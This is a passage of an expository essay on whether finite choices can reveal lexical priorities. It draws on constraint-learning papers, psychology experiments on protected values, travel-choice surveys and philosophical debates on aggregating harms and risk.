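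*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) instead generates new demonstrations meant to be informative about the constraint. A learner studying the doctor could do the same by offering versions of B with risks of one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and so on. Each refusal would raise the lower bound on her exchange rate tenfold. After ten refusals the bound would be 70 trillion headaches per death, which is still finite.

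A constraint that looks correct can also turn out to be wrong when the environment changes. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint learning recovers the states from which failure is unavoidable, not just the failures themselves. For example, a careful driver avoids being ten metres from a wall at high speed. A learner might conclude that this state is forbidden, but it would be safe with better brakes. The constraint therefore does not necessarily transfer to a vehicle with different dynamics. The driver's aim of never hitting the wall might transfer, but the learned constraint combines that aim with the limits of the old brakes.

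*ILCL* (2025) tests transfer by moving learned constraints to 18 new, randomly generated environments across three tasks. This is a better test than predicting more behaviour in the original environment, because it can expose a penalty that is too small or a constraint that describes the old dynamics. But the polytope argument also applies to finite versions of such tests, so they cannot rule out every penalty.

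### The Safety First axiom

The "infinitely bad" outcome described earlier comes from an axiom that Shakerinava and colleagues call Safety First. Let *o*† be this disaster, let *p* and *q* be any two lotteries that exclude it, and write ≺ for "is worse than". The axiom says that

$$\varepsilon\, o^{\dagger} + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q \quad \text{for every } \varepsilon > 0.$$

Together with their other assumptions, this implies that the better of any two lotteries is the one with the higher probability of safety or, if those probabilities are equal, the one that is better when no disaster happens.

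They apply the rule to an agent moving through a small grid for four steps, where leaving certain states carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster. From one starting state, the agent gives up a high reward on the right because going left is safer. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right and collects more reward. A learner who watched both journeys would see what a lexical priority predicts, but a scalar reward with a large enough penalty for disaster predicts the same journeys.

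The size of the penalty depends on the smallest risk observed. Give the best safe outcome a utility of 1, the worst safe outcome 0 and the disaster −*D*. Consider the hardest case, where an agent must accept the worst safe outcome or take the best one with a probability ε of disaster. The agent refuses the gamble if

$$(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon D < 0, \quad\text{or}\quad D > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

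With *D* at 2 million, it refuses every such gamble with a risk of one in a million or more, but accepts a risk of one in 3 million. The axiom covers every positive ε, but any finite record has a smallest ε, so no finite set of refusals can confirm the axiom, even if it includes gambles between all the safe outcomes at the risks observed.

A single accepted risk of disaster would show that someone does not follow Safety First, and people accept small risks constantly. Someone who drives across town to a better restaurant when she could have eaten at home has accepted a slightly higher chance of death in exchange for a better meal. If death is the disaster, she has violated the rule. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives people cannot trade off may be uncommon in practice. Under Safety First, the second reward would also rarely affect real decisions, because two options seldom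 have exactly the same probability of disaster.

This refutation works only if the driver thought about the risk. She may have treated a chance of one in several million as zero, in which case she could sincerely hold that nothing is worth risking her life for and still drive to dinner. To interpret her choice, the learner needs to know what she thought the probabilities were. Her behaviour alone does not separate those beliefs from her values, because she would have driven to the restaurant either if she thought the risk was low or if she assigned a low penalty to death.

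## People who say they will not trade

The driver who risked her life for a better dinner might still tell an interviewer that no meal is worth dying for. Many people also say they would not trade human life, forests or endangered species for other goods. Psychologists and economists have asked such people further questions, and some who had refused every trade then accepted one. Such a person may never have had a strict priority, or she may have made a mistake, given in to pressure or changed her mind.

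### Protected values

Psychologists call a value protected when people refuse to trade it for other things, especially money. Baron and Spranca (1997) propose in *Protected Values* that these values come from rules about actions. On this account, someone who refuses to let a company cut down a forest may be thinking "I must not take part in this" rather than "forests are infinitely more valuable than money".

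They predicted that people who refuse to trade would also have five other attitudes. These people would consider a small violation as bad as a large one, worry more about their own part in a violation than about other people's, regard the rule as a moral obligation, get angry at the idea of a trade, and tend to deny that anyone ever needs to make one. In five studies, all five attitudes correlated with refusing to trade. The correlations held even when participants had no way to tell the experimenters which values they were answering about, so a wish to look committed cannot fully explain them.

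A rule about actions can lead to different choices from a lexical priority over outcomes. If a vaccine would kill 100 children but save 1,000 from an epidemic, an official who puts preventing deaths first would use it, but someone with a rule against killing might refuse. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, cite earlier evidence that people with protected values are less willing than others to destroy one forest to prevent the destruction of several. A learner who assumed that these people gave forests lexical priority would predict the opposite. Their choices could still be lexical if their first priority were to avoid destroying forests themselves, so the learner has to find out what someone is protecting before testing whether it has lexical priority.

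### Asking for counterexamples

Baron and Leshner suspected that people say "never" because they haven't thought of the right exception. In the first of seven experiments, they read 50 students a list of 13 situations and asked whether each could be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. In 57 per cent of cases, the students said no benefit would be enough. The figure ranged from 28 per cent for eating tuna when the fishing boats kill dolphins to 90 per cent for a company dumping trash in a river. The interviewer then asked the students to think of benefits that would make the actions acceptable. They could do so for about half of their refusals, but withdrew only about 10 per cent of them.

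In a later online experiment with 63 people, which included a comparison group, some participants had to look for counterexamples to half of the items. This search changed people's answers: the share of protected values fell from 48 to 34 per cent for those items, but barely moved for the others, from 46 to 47 per cent.

In this experiment, participants found a counterexample in about two-thirds of the 51 cases in which they had started with a protected value. Twenty of the counterexamples were trades within the same good, such as sacrificing some species to save more species. Only nine involved giving up the protected good for something different, and the rest did not specify the benefit.

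Trades in kind are not evidence against a lexical priority. An official who puts preventing deaths first would accept one death to prevent ten. Of the 17 refusals that participants withdrew, nine followed a trade in kind, and these people may simply have realised that "no matter how great the benefits" covers more than money. Baron and Leshner add that their earlier questions, which were all about trades in kind, may have prompted such examples. The nine trades for something different may also fit a longer lexical order. A person who would let a plant go extinct to save human lives could rank lives first, species second and money third.

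They also studied what happens when two protected values conflict. Participants imagined being the US president and having to cut one of two government programmes, such as famine relief or the enforcement of civil rights laws. The analysis covered 32 people who had both protected and unprotected programmes. When both programmes in a pair were protected, they gave one programme priority in 53 per cent of cases, which a lexical order could explain. In 35 per cent of cases, they preferred to cut some from both. A strict order of the two programmes would rule this out, because the whole cut would come from the lower one. The figures for unprotected programmes, 57 and 45 per cent, were not significantly different.

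Not all refusals were careless, though. In another experiment, 50 people could choose qualified answers, including "unacceptable as a general rule" with exceptions. In 38 per cent of cases, they still said they could not imagine any situation in which the action would be acceptable.

### Small risks and small amounts

A lexical priority that extends to chances forbids taking even a tiny avoidable risk with the higher-priority good. Baron and Leshner tested whether people reason this way by asking 49 participants to imagine being officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from stomach aches to the extinction of several species, and the possible benefits from cheaper wheat to halving child malnutrition in the world's poorest countries. Participants rated each combination of harm and benefit at several probabilities of each. Baron and Leshner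 counted participants as having a protected value if they said the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or unacceptable even then.

The table shows how often they approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

| Chance of harm | Without a protected value | With a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

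People with protected values were much more cautious, but they still approved the wheat in 43 per cent of cases when the risk was smallest. Respondents were also more likely to claim a protected value when the benefit was cheaper wheat for Americans (30 per cent) than when it was less malnutrition (19 per cent). If they had meant that no benefit could justify the harm, the kind of benefit should not have affected their answers.

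Baron and Leshner acknowledge that people may treat very low probabilities as zero, as the driver might have done. In their last experiment, they therefore varied the amount of harm as well as its probability. They asked 52 people about ten issues, including extinctions, racial discrimination and child labour, with between one and 125 occurrences of each harm. Among the 29 people who had both protected and unprotected values, the amount of harm affected responses about as much for protected values as for unprotected ones. When protected values were involved, people accepted a one-in-ten-million chance of a single occurrence more than half the time. If they had rounded that chance down to zero, it is hard to see why 125 occurrences at the same probability would have bothered them more than one.

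Accepting a small risk doesn't commit someone to accepting a certain loss. Baron and Leshner argue that it does unless the value of the benefit has an upper limit, and the official with a bounded value is such a case. She scores programmes by $g + s/(s+1)$, so relieving one headache is worth half as much to her as preventing a death. She would accept a one-in-ten-million risk of a death to relieve that headache, but she can sincerely say that no number of headaches is worth a life, because relieving them is always worth less to her than preventing one death.

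This is a problem for Baron and Leshner's proposal to measure trade-offs with small amounts and extrapolate to larger ones. The official's answer about one headache would suggest that she values a death at no more than ten million headaches. A better test is to repeat the offer and let the risks and benefits add up. Each further headache is worth less to her, so she would stop after about 3,160 offers, whereas someone with a constant exchange rate who accepted the first offer would accept all of them. Repetition is also closer to how policies work. Baron and Leshner point out that a government that keeps taking the same small risk will almost certainly cause some losses eventually.

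### Travellers who always choose the cheapest route

Economists find similar refusals in stated-choice surveys, which ask people to choose between hypothetical options. Hess, Rose and Polak (2010), in *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, reanalysed four surveys about travel. In the Danish survey, 2,197 people made up to eight choices between a cheaper route and a faster one. About 16 per cent (349 people) always took the cheaper route, and 6 per cent (125) always took the faster one. If everyone had answered at random, about ten people would have shown each pattern.

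Each choice puts a bound on how much a person values time. If the faster route costs ten kroner more and saves a quarter of an hour, someone who takes it values her time at 40 kroner an hour or more. People who always choose the cheaper route give only an upper bound, and those who always choose the faster route give only a lower bound, so their answers are one-sided like the official's refusals. In Hess and colleagues' model, the average value of time was 38 kroner an hour. Leaving out the people who always chose the cheaper route raised it to 56, and leaving out only those who always chose the faster route lowered it to 28.

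A perfectly consistent record does not show that someone answered carefully. Of the 1,699 people who sometimes chose the cheaper route and sometimes the faster one, and who didn't pick the first route every time or the second route every time, about two-thirds contradicted themselves by paying more for time in one choice than they had refused to pay in another. People who always took the cheaper route could not contradict themselves in this way, even if they never looked at the travel times.

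Hess and colleagues discuss several explanations for one-sided answers. Some people may decide by one attribute alone. Others may trade only above a threshold that the survey's offers never reached. Tired or bored respondents may look at only one attribute to save effort, and opponents of road tolls may reject every toll road in the hope of influencing policy. Hess and colleagues say it is generally impossible to tell which explanation is right without further information from the respondents.

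The data may not even show which attribute a person puts first. In one of two Australian surveys, 304 commuters chose between routes that differed in tolls, several kinds of travel time and how much the travel time varied. 125 commuters always chose the lowest toll, and 68 always chose the least variable travel time. Adding the counts for the three patterns based on kinds of travel time brings the total to 250. But only 137 people showed any of these patterns or always stuck to their usual route, so many people's answers must have been consistent with putting any one of two or more attributes first.

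Better survey questions could separate some of the explanations:

- If the offers were too small, people should start to trade when a more expensive route saves them much more time. Hess and colleagues warn that very large offers can make the survey unrealistic.
- If someone looks only at the price to save effort, she should choose more or less arbitrarily when two routes cost the same. A traveller with a lexical priority for low cost would take the faster one.
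- If someone is protesting against tolls, she should be willing to pay for speed in another way, such as by using more fuel.

The other Australian survey listed tolls and running costs separately, which gives some evidence on protest. Of its 243 commuters, 28 always chose the lowest toll, but none always chose the lowest running cost. Someone who put saving money first would look at the total, so these 28 seem to have cared about tolls in particular. They may have been protesting, or the differences in tolls may have been more noticeable.

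Hess and colleagues also tried adding a fixed penalty for every toll road to the model, whatever the size of the toll. Without this penalty, opposition to all tolls can look like extreme sensitivity to their price. In the survey with 304 commuters, adding it raised the estimated amount commuters would pay in tolls to avoid crawling traffic from A$20 to A$33 an hour. Results from the other survey were mixed.

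Researchers can also ask people what matters to them. *Lexicographic answering in travel choice* (Killi, Nossum and Veisten, 2007) examined how much respondents in three surveys cared about the attribute that dominated their choices. Someone who always picks the cheapest route but says that cost hardly matters to her is probably simplifying the decision. If she says that cost matters enormously, she could have a lexical priority, or she could be willing to pay more only for a large improvement in something else.

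### Compromises in a war dilemma

Surveys that offer two options at a time force people to favour one good or the other. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, let people choose something in between. In their dilemma, country A is certain to win a war against country B and can shorten it by bombing civilians. If A bombs nobody, six million soldiers will die. If it kills four million civilians, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. Between these extremes, killing four more civilians saves about six more soldiers. Participants chose the outcome they thought was morally right in each of 21 scenarios with different numbers.

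The study was partly a test of a theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene. As Guzmán and colleagues describe it, people feel an emotional alarm against harming bystanders, a prohibition they cannot weigh against other values, while their deliberate reasoning favours saving the most lives. Guzmán and colleagues argue that people who think this way should choose either to bomb nobody or to kill all the civilians needed for an immediate surrender.

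Many participants chose a compromise. Someone who would spare two million civilians and save three million soldiers does not give strict priority to sparing civilians, saving soldiers or minimising total deaths. The first priority would require sparing all four million civilians, and each of the other two would require killing them all.

People might also choose a number in the middle because they are confused or don't want to commit themselves. To check for this, Guzmán and colleagues used the generalised axiom of revealed preference. When a person chooses an outcome, we assume she likes it at least as much as every available outcome. We also assume that more survivors are better, so she likes it strictly more than any outcome that is worse than one of the available ones. Her choices satisfy the axiom if these comparisons never form a cycle containing a strict preference.

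As an example of a violation, suppose a participant in the scenario above spares one million civilians and saves 4.5 million soldiers. She could have spared 1.5 million civilians and saved 3.75 million soldiers, so she must prefer her choice to sparing 1.5 million civilians and saving only 2.5 million soldiers. In another scenario, killing two million civilians would save ten million soldiers, and each civilian killed saves five. Here she spares 1.5 million civilians and saves 2.5 million soldiers. But she could have spared one million civilians and saved five million soldiers, which is better than her first choice. Her two choices therefore imply opposite preferences, and no utility function that rises with both kinds of survivors could produce both choices.

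Guzmán and colleagues report that participants' judgments satisfied the axiom. They conclude that people have a mental system that weighs conflicting moral values and picks the outcome that seems most right. Greene replied that his theory does not rule out compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that the theory still cannot explain compromises that obey the axioms of rational choice.

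The evidence against a strict priority is that people chose compromises, not that their choices satisfy the axiom. The choices of a person who never bombs anyone also satisfy it, as does any finite record of lexical choices, because a steep enough trade-off would produce the same record.

Even consistent compromises can come from a lexical rule with a target. Suppose someone first spares one million civilians, or all of them if there are fewer, and then saves as many soldiers as possible. She compromises whenever more than one million civilians are at risk, and she never violates the axiom, but she would not sacrifice any of the first million civilians to save any number of soldiers. A learner could check for this rule by changing how many soldiers each civilian's death would save. She would spare one million civilians every time, while someone weighing the two groups would usually change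 how many civilians they spared.

### What yielding shows

Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held". They define a person's values as the judgments she endorses on reflection, rather than her first answers. If she withdraws a refusal as soon as she thinks of a cure for malaria, the refusal was an overgeneralisation by this definition. One deliberate trade refutes a strict priority, so her later answer would show that she does not have one.

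That conclusion assumes that her later answer reflects her values better than her first. The experiments with counterexamples give some reason to doubt this, because the challenge went in only one direction. The interviewer told students that some of their answers might not really be protected values and asked them to find exceptions. Nobody asked the students who were willing to trade to imagine a trade they would regret. In one experiment, challenges made people withdraw some protected values, but some unchallenged values became protected, and the overall share of protected values fell only from 57 to 54 per cent.

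The order of the questions also affected the answers. In the experiment that varied the amount of harm, people accepted harm to their protected values 36 per cent of the time if they rated the specific cases first, but only 18 per cent if they stated their values first. Baron and Leshner suggest that the second group may have tried to be consistent with what they had said. Both groups answered the same questions, so a learner with data from only one group would misjudge how firm these values are.

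Whether giving up a refusal to trade counts as progress also depends on one's moral theory. In *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, Baron says he assumes utilitarianism as the standard for judging decisions, and he includes protected values among the biases that reflection can reduce. A person who thinks that some things should not be traded could describe the same change as being talked out of a correct view.

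People may also accept a trade and then regret it. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, found that when trade-offs put a price on sacred values, people responded with moral outrage and "cleansing" (attempts to restore their sense of being moral). Baron and Leshner accept that people who discover they have violated a value may regret the action and keep the value. If someone accepts a trade in an interview but is ashamed of it the next day, her acceptance is poor evidence of what she endorses on reflection.

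To investigate this, a learner could return some weeks later, show her both answers and ask which she stands by. If she still stands by the trade, the learner can conclude that she has no strict priority now, but not that she never had one. She may have had one until she heard a good argument against it. In that case, both answers were accurate when she gave them, and a single exchange rate fitted to all her answers would describe a preference she never had. The learner should also challenge people who accept trades as hard as it challenges those who refuse them.

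Pressure is a less plausible explanation for the results about small risks, because nobody in those experiments pressed the participants to give up a refusal. The wheat questionnaire asked them to redo ratings only when they had rated the worse of two options higher. Many participants rejected all harm but accepted a small risk of it in the same questionnaire, which is hard to reconcile with a strict priority unless they misunderstood the questions or ignored the risk. But in the wheat experiment, people with protected values withheld approval in 57 per cent of cases even when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. Those refusals may express a lexical priority, or these people may have been willing to accept the risk, but only for a much larger benefit.

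## One grave harm against many small ones

Some people who refused to approve the engineered wheat may have believed that small benefits to many people can never outweigh one grave harm. Philosophers usually discuss this belief by comparing one death with a very large number of headaches. According to several theories, preventing the death matters more than relieving any number of headaches. These theories differ on harms in between, such as broken legs, and on risks of death.

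### Three views about adding up harms

Full aggregation is the view that enough small harms can outweigh any large one. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends this view for consequentialists, who judge actions by how good their results are. He argues that it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent a large enough finite number of headaches, a claim he calls "life for headaches".

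Defenders of lexical superiority disagree. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) distinguish strong and weak forms. One good is strongly superior to another if any amount of it, however small, is better than any amount of the other. It is weakly superior if some large enough amount of it is better than any amount of the other. They trace the distinction to James Griffin, who in 1986 called the strong form "trumping" and the weak form "discontinuity". Griffin found it plausible that fifty years at a very high level of well-being are better than any number of years barely worth living. On his view, each extra year keeps its value, but no number of them can add up to the value of the fifty years.

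An official with a lexical priority treats preventing deaths as strongly superior to relieving headaches. The official who valued *s* headaches at 3*s*/(*s* + 1) treated preventing deaths as only weakly superior, since enough headaches could outweigh two deaths but no number could outweigh three.

Limited aggregation lets some harms add up but not others. According to *On the Moral Importance of Numbers*, Frances Kamm first outlined this position in 2007, and Alex Voorhoeve later developed it in detail. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) notes that many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than one person from death, and that many would save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. He explains both judgments with a principle he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim to help is relevant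 only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim, and one should satisfy the relevant claims with the greatest total strength. When the competing claim is to be saved from death, a claim to avoid being permanently bedridden is relevant, but a claim to avoid a headache is not.

### Three models of the same refusals

Suppose the official has always chosen to prevent one death rather than relieve headaches, in offers of up to 1,000 headaches. A learner considers three models of her. She may have a lexical priority that extends to chances. She may have a constant exchange rate of one million headaches per death. Or she may have a bounded value, in which preventing a death is worth 1 and relieving *n* headaches is worth

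$$v(n) = \frac{0.5\,n}{n+1000}.$$

All three models fit her choices. Relieving 1,000 headaches is worth 0.001 times as much as preventing a death under the constant-rate model and 0.25 times as much under the bounded-value model, so both models predict that she prevents the death. The learner next asks her to choose between relieving a billion headaches and preventing a certain death, and then between relieving a billion headaches and removing a one-in-10,000 risk of a death.

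| Model | Certain death | One-in-10,000 risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical priority | prevents the death | removes the risk |
| Constant rate of one million | relieves the headaches | relieves the headaches |
| Bounded value | prevents the death | relieves the headaches |

At the constant rate, a billion headaches are as bad as 1,000 deaths. Under the bounded value, they are just under half as bad as one death, which makes them less bad than a certain death but far worse than a one-in-10,000 chance of one.

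Her two answers would rule out at least two of these models, but close variants of each model might still fit them. If she protects the life both times, she could have a constant rate above ten trillion headaches per death, or a bounded value with a ceiling below 0.0001. If she prevents the certain death but accepts the risk, she could still have a constant rate between a billion and ten trillion headaches per death.

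This last answer puts an upper limit on her rate, so the learner can next offer to relieve 20 trillion headaches instead of preventing a certain death. An official with any constant rate within that limit would accept. If she refuses, no constant rate fits her choices, provided that she weighs deaths by their probability. In earlier sections, a steep enough trade-off could always reproduce a finite record of lexical choices. No such trade-off works here because the official accepted a risk that a lexical official would have refused.

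### The chain test

Few people could confidently answer a question about 20 trillion headaches. Norcross's main argument suggests comparing harms that are close in severity, so that smaller numbers can be used to find an upper limit on the official's exchange rate. A mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, but hardly anyone would prevent one sprain rather than billions of headaches. Enough sprains are worse than a broken ankle. Norcross continues through increasingly severe harms, such as mutilation, up to a death.

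Suppose the official would prevent:

- 20 lost legs rather than one death,
- 100 broken ankles rather than one lost leg,
- 10 sprained ankles rather than one broken ankle,
- 50 headaches rather than one sprained ankle.

If she would make each trade any number of times, she should prefer preventing 2,000 broken ankles to preventing 20 lost legs. She should also prefer preventing 20,000 sprains to preventing those broken ankles, and relieving a million headaches to preventing those sprains. By transitivity, she should relieve a million headaches rather than prevent one death. In general, if she accepts trades of $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_k$ lesser harms for one greater harm along a chain, her exchange rate between the ends is at most

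$$r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_k.$$

This conclusion requires transitivity and repeatability. Repeatability means that someone who accepts a trade once would accept it any number of times. Suppose she accepts the four trades but would still prevent a death rather than relieve a million headaches. No weighted sum fits her choices, and the learner can find out which assumption she rejects by asking about the larger trades. If she accepts 2,000 broken ankles for 20 lost legs, 20,000 sprains for 2,000 broken ankles, and a million headaches for 20,000 sprains, her preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity. If she refuses any of those, she rejects repeatability. If she makes no mistakes, eight choices are enough to tell which assumption she rejects.

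Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, gives a chain with only two steps. One death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since about five of them would die. It is also better for five million people each to run that risk than for each to have a moderate headache for 24 hours. It follows that one death is better than five million headaches.

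The comparison between risks and headaches is persuasive for one person, who might well prefer the risk to the headache. If these headaches count like the others, the bounded official agrees about the first person, because relieving one headache is worth about 0.0005 of a death to her, or 500 times the risk. But each further headache is worth less, and after about 21,400 people she would rather remove the next person's risk than relieve the next headache. For all five million people together, the headaches are worth less than half a death to her and the risks add up to five deaths, so she removes the risks.

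An obvious problem with her view is that bounded values require us to value different people's well-being differently, an objection Martin Smith raises in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. By the time the official stops, one more person's headache counts about a five-hundredth as much as the first person's, although it hurts just as much.

### Where a chain must break

Someone who puts a death above any number of headaches must give up the idea that each harm in the chain can be outweighed by enough of the next. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove this for rankings that are complete and transitive and that satisfy a condition they call Independence: one item is at least as good as another exactly when replacing the second with the first leaves any collection at least as good. In such a ranking, if the first item in a chain is strongly superior to the last, some item must be strongly superior to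 the very next one. Otherwise every item could be outweighed by some number of the next, and multiplying those numbers would give an amount of the last item that outweighs the first.

Without Independence, the break can be much smaller. In their simplest example, three items are worth 5, 3 and 2, and each further item of the same type adds half as much value as the one before. Suppose the items are preventing harms X, Y and Z. Preventing three Ys is worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 5.25, which outweighs preventing one X, and preventing three Zs is worth 3.5, which outweighs preventing one Y. By the chain test, preventing nine Zs should then outweigh preventing one X. But preventing nine Zs is worth only about 3.99, and preventing more can never bring the total above 4, so no number of Zs outweighs one X.

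In the example, X is still weakly superior to its neighbour Y, because preventing two Xs is worth 7.5 and preventing any number of Ys is worth at most 6. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove, without assuming Independence, that if the first item in any such chain is weakly superior to the last, some item is weakly superior to the next. So if the official ranks everything transitively and puts one death above any number of headaches, the chain must contain two neighbouring harms where preventing enough of the worse one beats preventing any number of the milder one. This is hard to accept if the two harms barely differ.

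They suggest two responses. One is to conclude that there is no superiority after all, which they find more plausible for pleasures that differ slightly in intensity. The other is to accept that one good can be weakly superior to another without being much better. They think this may be unproblematic if well-being consists of several distinct goods, such as achievement and personal relationships.

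A learner who only compares one case of a harm with many cases of a milder one could miss weak superiority. In the example, for every pair of neighbouring harms, enough cases of the milder harm outweigh one case of the worse harm. To detect weak superiority, the learner has to ask about several cases of the worse harm together, as in the questions about 20 lost legs or 2,000 broken ankles.

### Rejecting transitivity

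Larry Temkin keeps every step of the chain and rejects transitivity instead. Norcross describes Temkin's argument, which Stuart Rachels devised. Temkin compares very long lives that are alike except for the pain in them. The first contains two years of excruciating torture, the next contains four years of slightly milder torture, the next eight years of something slightly milder still, and so on. The last contains about 32 million years of pain from a mildly annoying hangnail. Temkin holds that each life is worse than the one before it, because the pain is only slightly milder and lasts much longer. He also holds that the first life is worse than the last.

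Temkin explains the comparison between the two ends of the series with a numerical model. The badness of torture ranges from 0 to 10, depending on how long it lasts, and two years might score 7. The badness of a hangnail never exceeds 1. These are scores on a single bounded scale, so they cannot produce a cycle. Norcross points out that if each life in the series is worse than the one before, every life after the two years of torture must score above 7, including the one with the hangnail.

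Norcross also challenges the claim that no amount of minor discomfort is as bad as two years of torture. In Temkin's example, the tortured life is worth living overall. Norcross imagines another life with tasteless food, a tedious job, contemptuous coworkers, a lumpy bed and a hangnail, and keeps adding minor troubles until the life isn't worth living. That life is then worse than the one with torture, although it contains nothing like torture. He concedes that this doesn't prove that a hangnail alone could be as bad as torture.

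Limited aggregation can also produce cycles. Suppose a broken leg is relevant to being permanently bedridden but not to death, and the official follows Voorhoeve's principle. She has to choose which of three groups to save:

- one person from death,
- 1,000 people from being bedridden,
- ten million people from broken legs.

She saves the 1,000 rather than the one person facing death, and (if broken legs are bad enough) the ten million facing broken legs rather than the 1,000. But she saves the one rather than the ten million, because claims to be spared a broken leg are irrelevant when someone faces death. If all three groups need help at once, the one person's claim makes the broken legs irrelevant, so she saves the 1,000. She would save the ten million if only they and the 1,000 needed help, which violates the consistency condition from Fishburn's exercise.

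These four choices would rule out a strict lexical priority, a steep trade-off and a bounded value, because each of those models ranks all three options in a single order. Limited aggregation is therefore easier to detect than strict superiority, although with real people the learner would have to repeat the questions to allow for mistakes. The choices would not show that broken legs are irrelevant to a death no matter how many there are, since the official refused only ten million of them.

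### Absolute priorities under risk

Ethical theories with absolute priorities usually specify what to do when the results are certain. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) raises the problem of what these theories require when the results are uncertain. *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) describes their main case. A skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. If killing an innocent person is always wrong, the theory must specify how sure we have to be of his guilt before we may shoot.

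Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to apply a lexical priority to risky actions and objects to all of them. If the priority applies whenever an action has any chance of violating it, it forbids almost everything, because almost every action has some chance of killing someone. If it applies only when the violation is certain, it almost never matters. The third option is a threshold, such as a one-in-10,000 chance of a death, below which large enough benefits can justify the risk.

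A risk threshold can permit each of several actions but forbid them all together. Suppose the official can relieve headaches by creating a one-in-20,000 risk of death. The risk is below the threshold, so she may take it. If she does so on 20,000 independent occasions, the chance that at least one person dies is 63 per cent. Huemer gives the example of a criminal court that must never punish an innocent person. Even if the court convicts only when the probability of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold, the chance that a system trying millions of defendants punishes at least one innocent person will almost certainly exceed the threshold.

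One could apply the threshold to the whole series of actions. Huemer replies that the standard of proof would then have to rise with every trial. If each person counted only the risks they had created, he says, the standard would instead depend on which trials the jurors had sat on before. Others forbid only intentional harm to innocent people, arguing that people can be certain of their own intentions. But people often can't be certain whether the person they intend to harm is innocent, as with the skier.

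Another reply limits the risk to each individual. In Huemer's counterexample, the limit is 10 per cent, and a soldier can end a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Nobody in the cities faces a risk above 10 per cent, so the view permits destroying a city and forbids shooting the man. Huemer prefers to give every moral reason a finite weight *W* and count a probability *p* of violating it as *pW*. An official with a constant exchange rate treats risks the same way.

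Some philosophers have instead tried to fit lexical priorities into decision theory. Giving a death infinite negative value doesn't work. Smith imagines a patient who will die without treatment. Three drugs would cure him, but they carry a 20 per cent, a 1 per cent and a one-in-100-million risk of killing him. All three have an expected value of minus infinity, so expected value can't rank the safest drug first. Ranking options by lists of numbers, compared entry by entry as in Hausner's theorem, solves this problem but still forbids taking any extra risk of death to relieve headaches. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Moral priorities under risk*, therefore combines lists with a rule for ignoring very small risks. Smith adopts both ideas but uses the abnormality of the outcome, rather than its probability, to decide which risks to ignore.

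In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue that absolutists can answer their critics with ordinary expected utility theory. Smith attributes to them the bounded official's view that each further headache could matter less, so that the headaches' total badness stays below that of a death.

An official who ignores risks of death below one in 10,000 can be hard to tell from one who values relieving *n* headaches at 0.0001*n*/(*n* + 1000) of a death. Neither would let someone die for certain to relieve any number of headaches. When the number of headaches is enormous, both switch from removing the risk to relieving the headaches once the risk falls below about one in 10,000. The learner can separate them by fixing the risk at one in 20,000 and varying the number of headaches. The first official will accept that risk to relieve a single headache, but the second will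 accept it only to relieve more than 1,000.

### What ordinary risks show

If the driver who crossed town for a better dinner thought about the risk, she doesn't follow the Safety First axiom. But she could still refuse to accept a certain death in return for any number of good dinners, if she ignores risks below some threshold or if the total value she places on good dinners is bounded.

Public policy is a better test because it adds up many small risks. Norcross observes that a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many lives in the United States each year, but would inconvenience many people. Most people think there is no duty to impose one. He argues that they have therefore accepted something much like letting one person die to spare many others a headache. Someone who has considered the numbers and supports a higher limit has accepted several deaths,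 not just a small risk of one. This is evidence that she doesn't believe one death outweighs any amount of convenience, though she could still believe that a million deaths would.

People might treat the two cases differently because setting a speed limit lets people die rather than killing them. To test this explanation, Norcross imagines Fred, who is carrying the only cure for an outbreak of minor headaches when he passes a drowning baby. If he stops to save her, he will miss his train and the headaches will go untreated. Leaving the baby would only be letting her die, but Norcross expects people to find it about as objectionable as killing someone to prevent headaches.

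If the official supports the higher speed limit but says that Fred must save the baby no matter how many headaches he could prevent, her two answers seem to conflict. Norcross thinks she should change her mind about the baby. Some of his readers changed their minds about the speed limit instead. He replies that the same reasoning supports a limit of 40 or 30 miles per hour, or even the abolition of private cars, which very few people accept. The learner cannot assume that she would revise her answer about the baby, so it should ask her.

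Many people have also never made a choice about speed limits. Norcross notes that the issue played no part in the 1994 congressional elections, so voters often didn't know their candidates' positions. A vote in those elections is therefore almost no evidence of how a person weighs deaths against convenience.

### What finite choices leave open

Choices about risks and chains can establish that headaches don't add up at a constant rate for the official. They can't establish that headaches never add up to a death. Suppose she prevents a certain death rather than relieve 20 trillion headaches, but relieves a billion headaches rather than remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death. The bounded value fits these choices, but so does

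$$u(n) = 0.03\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{n}{1000}\right),$$

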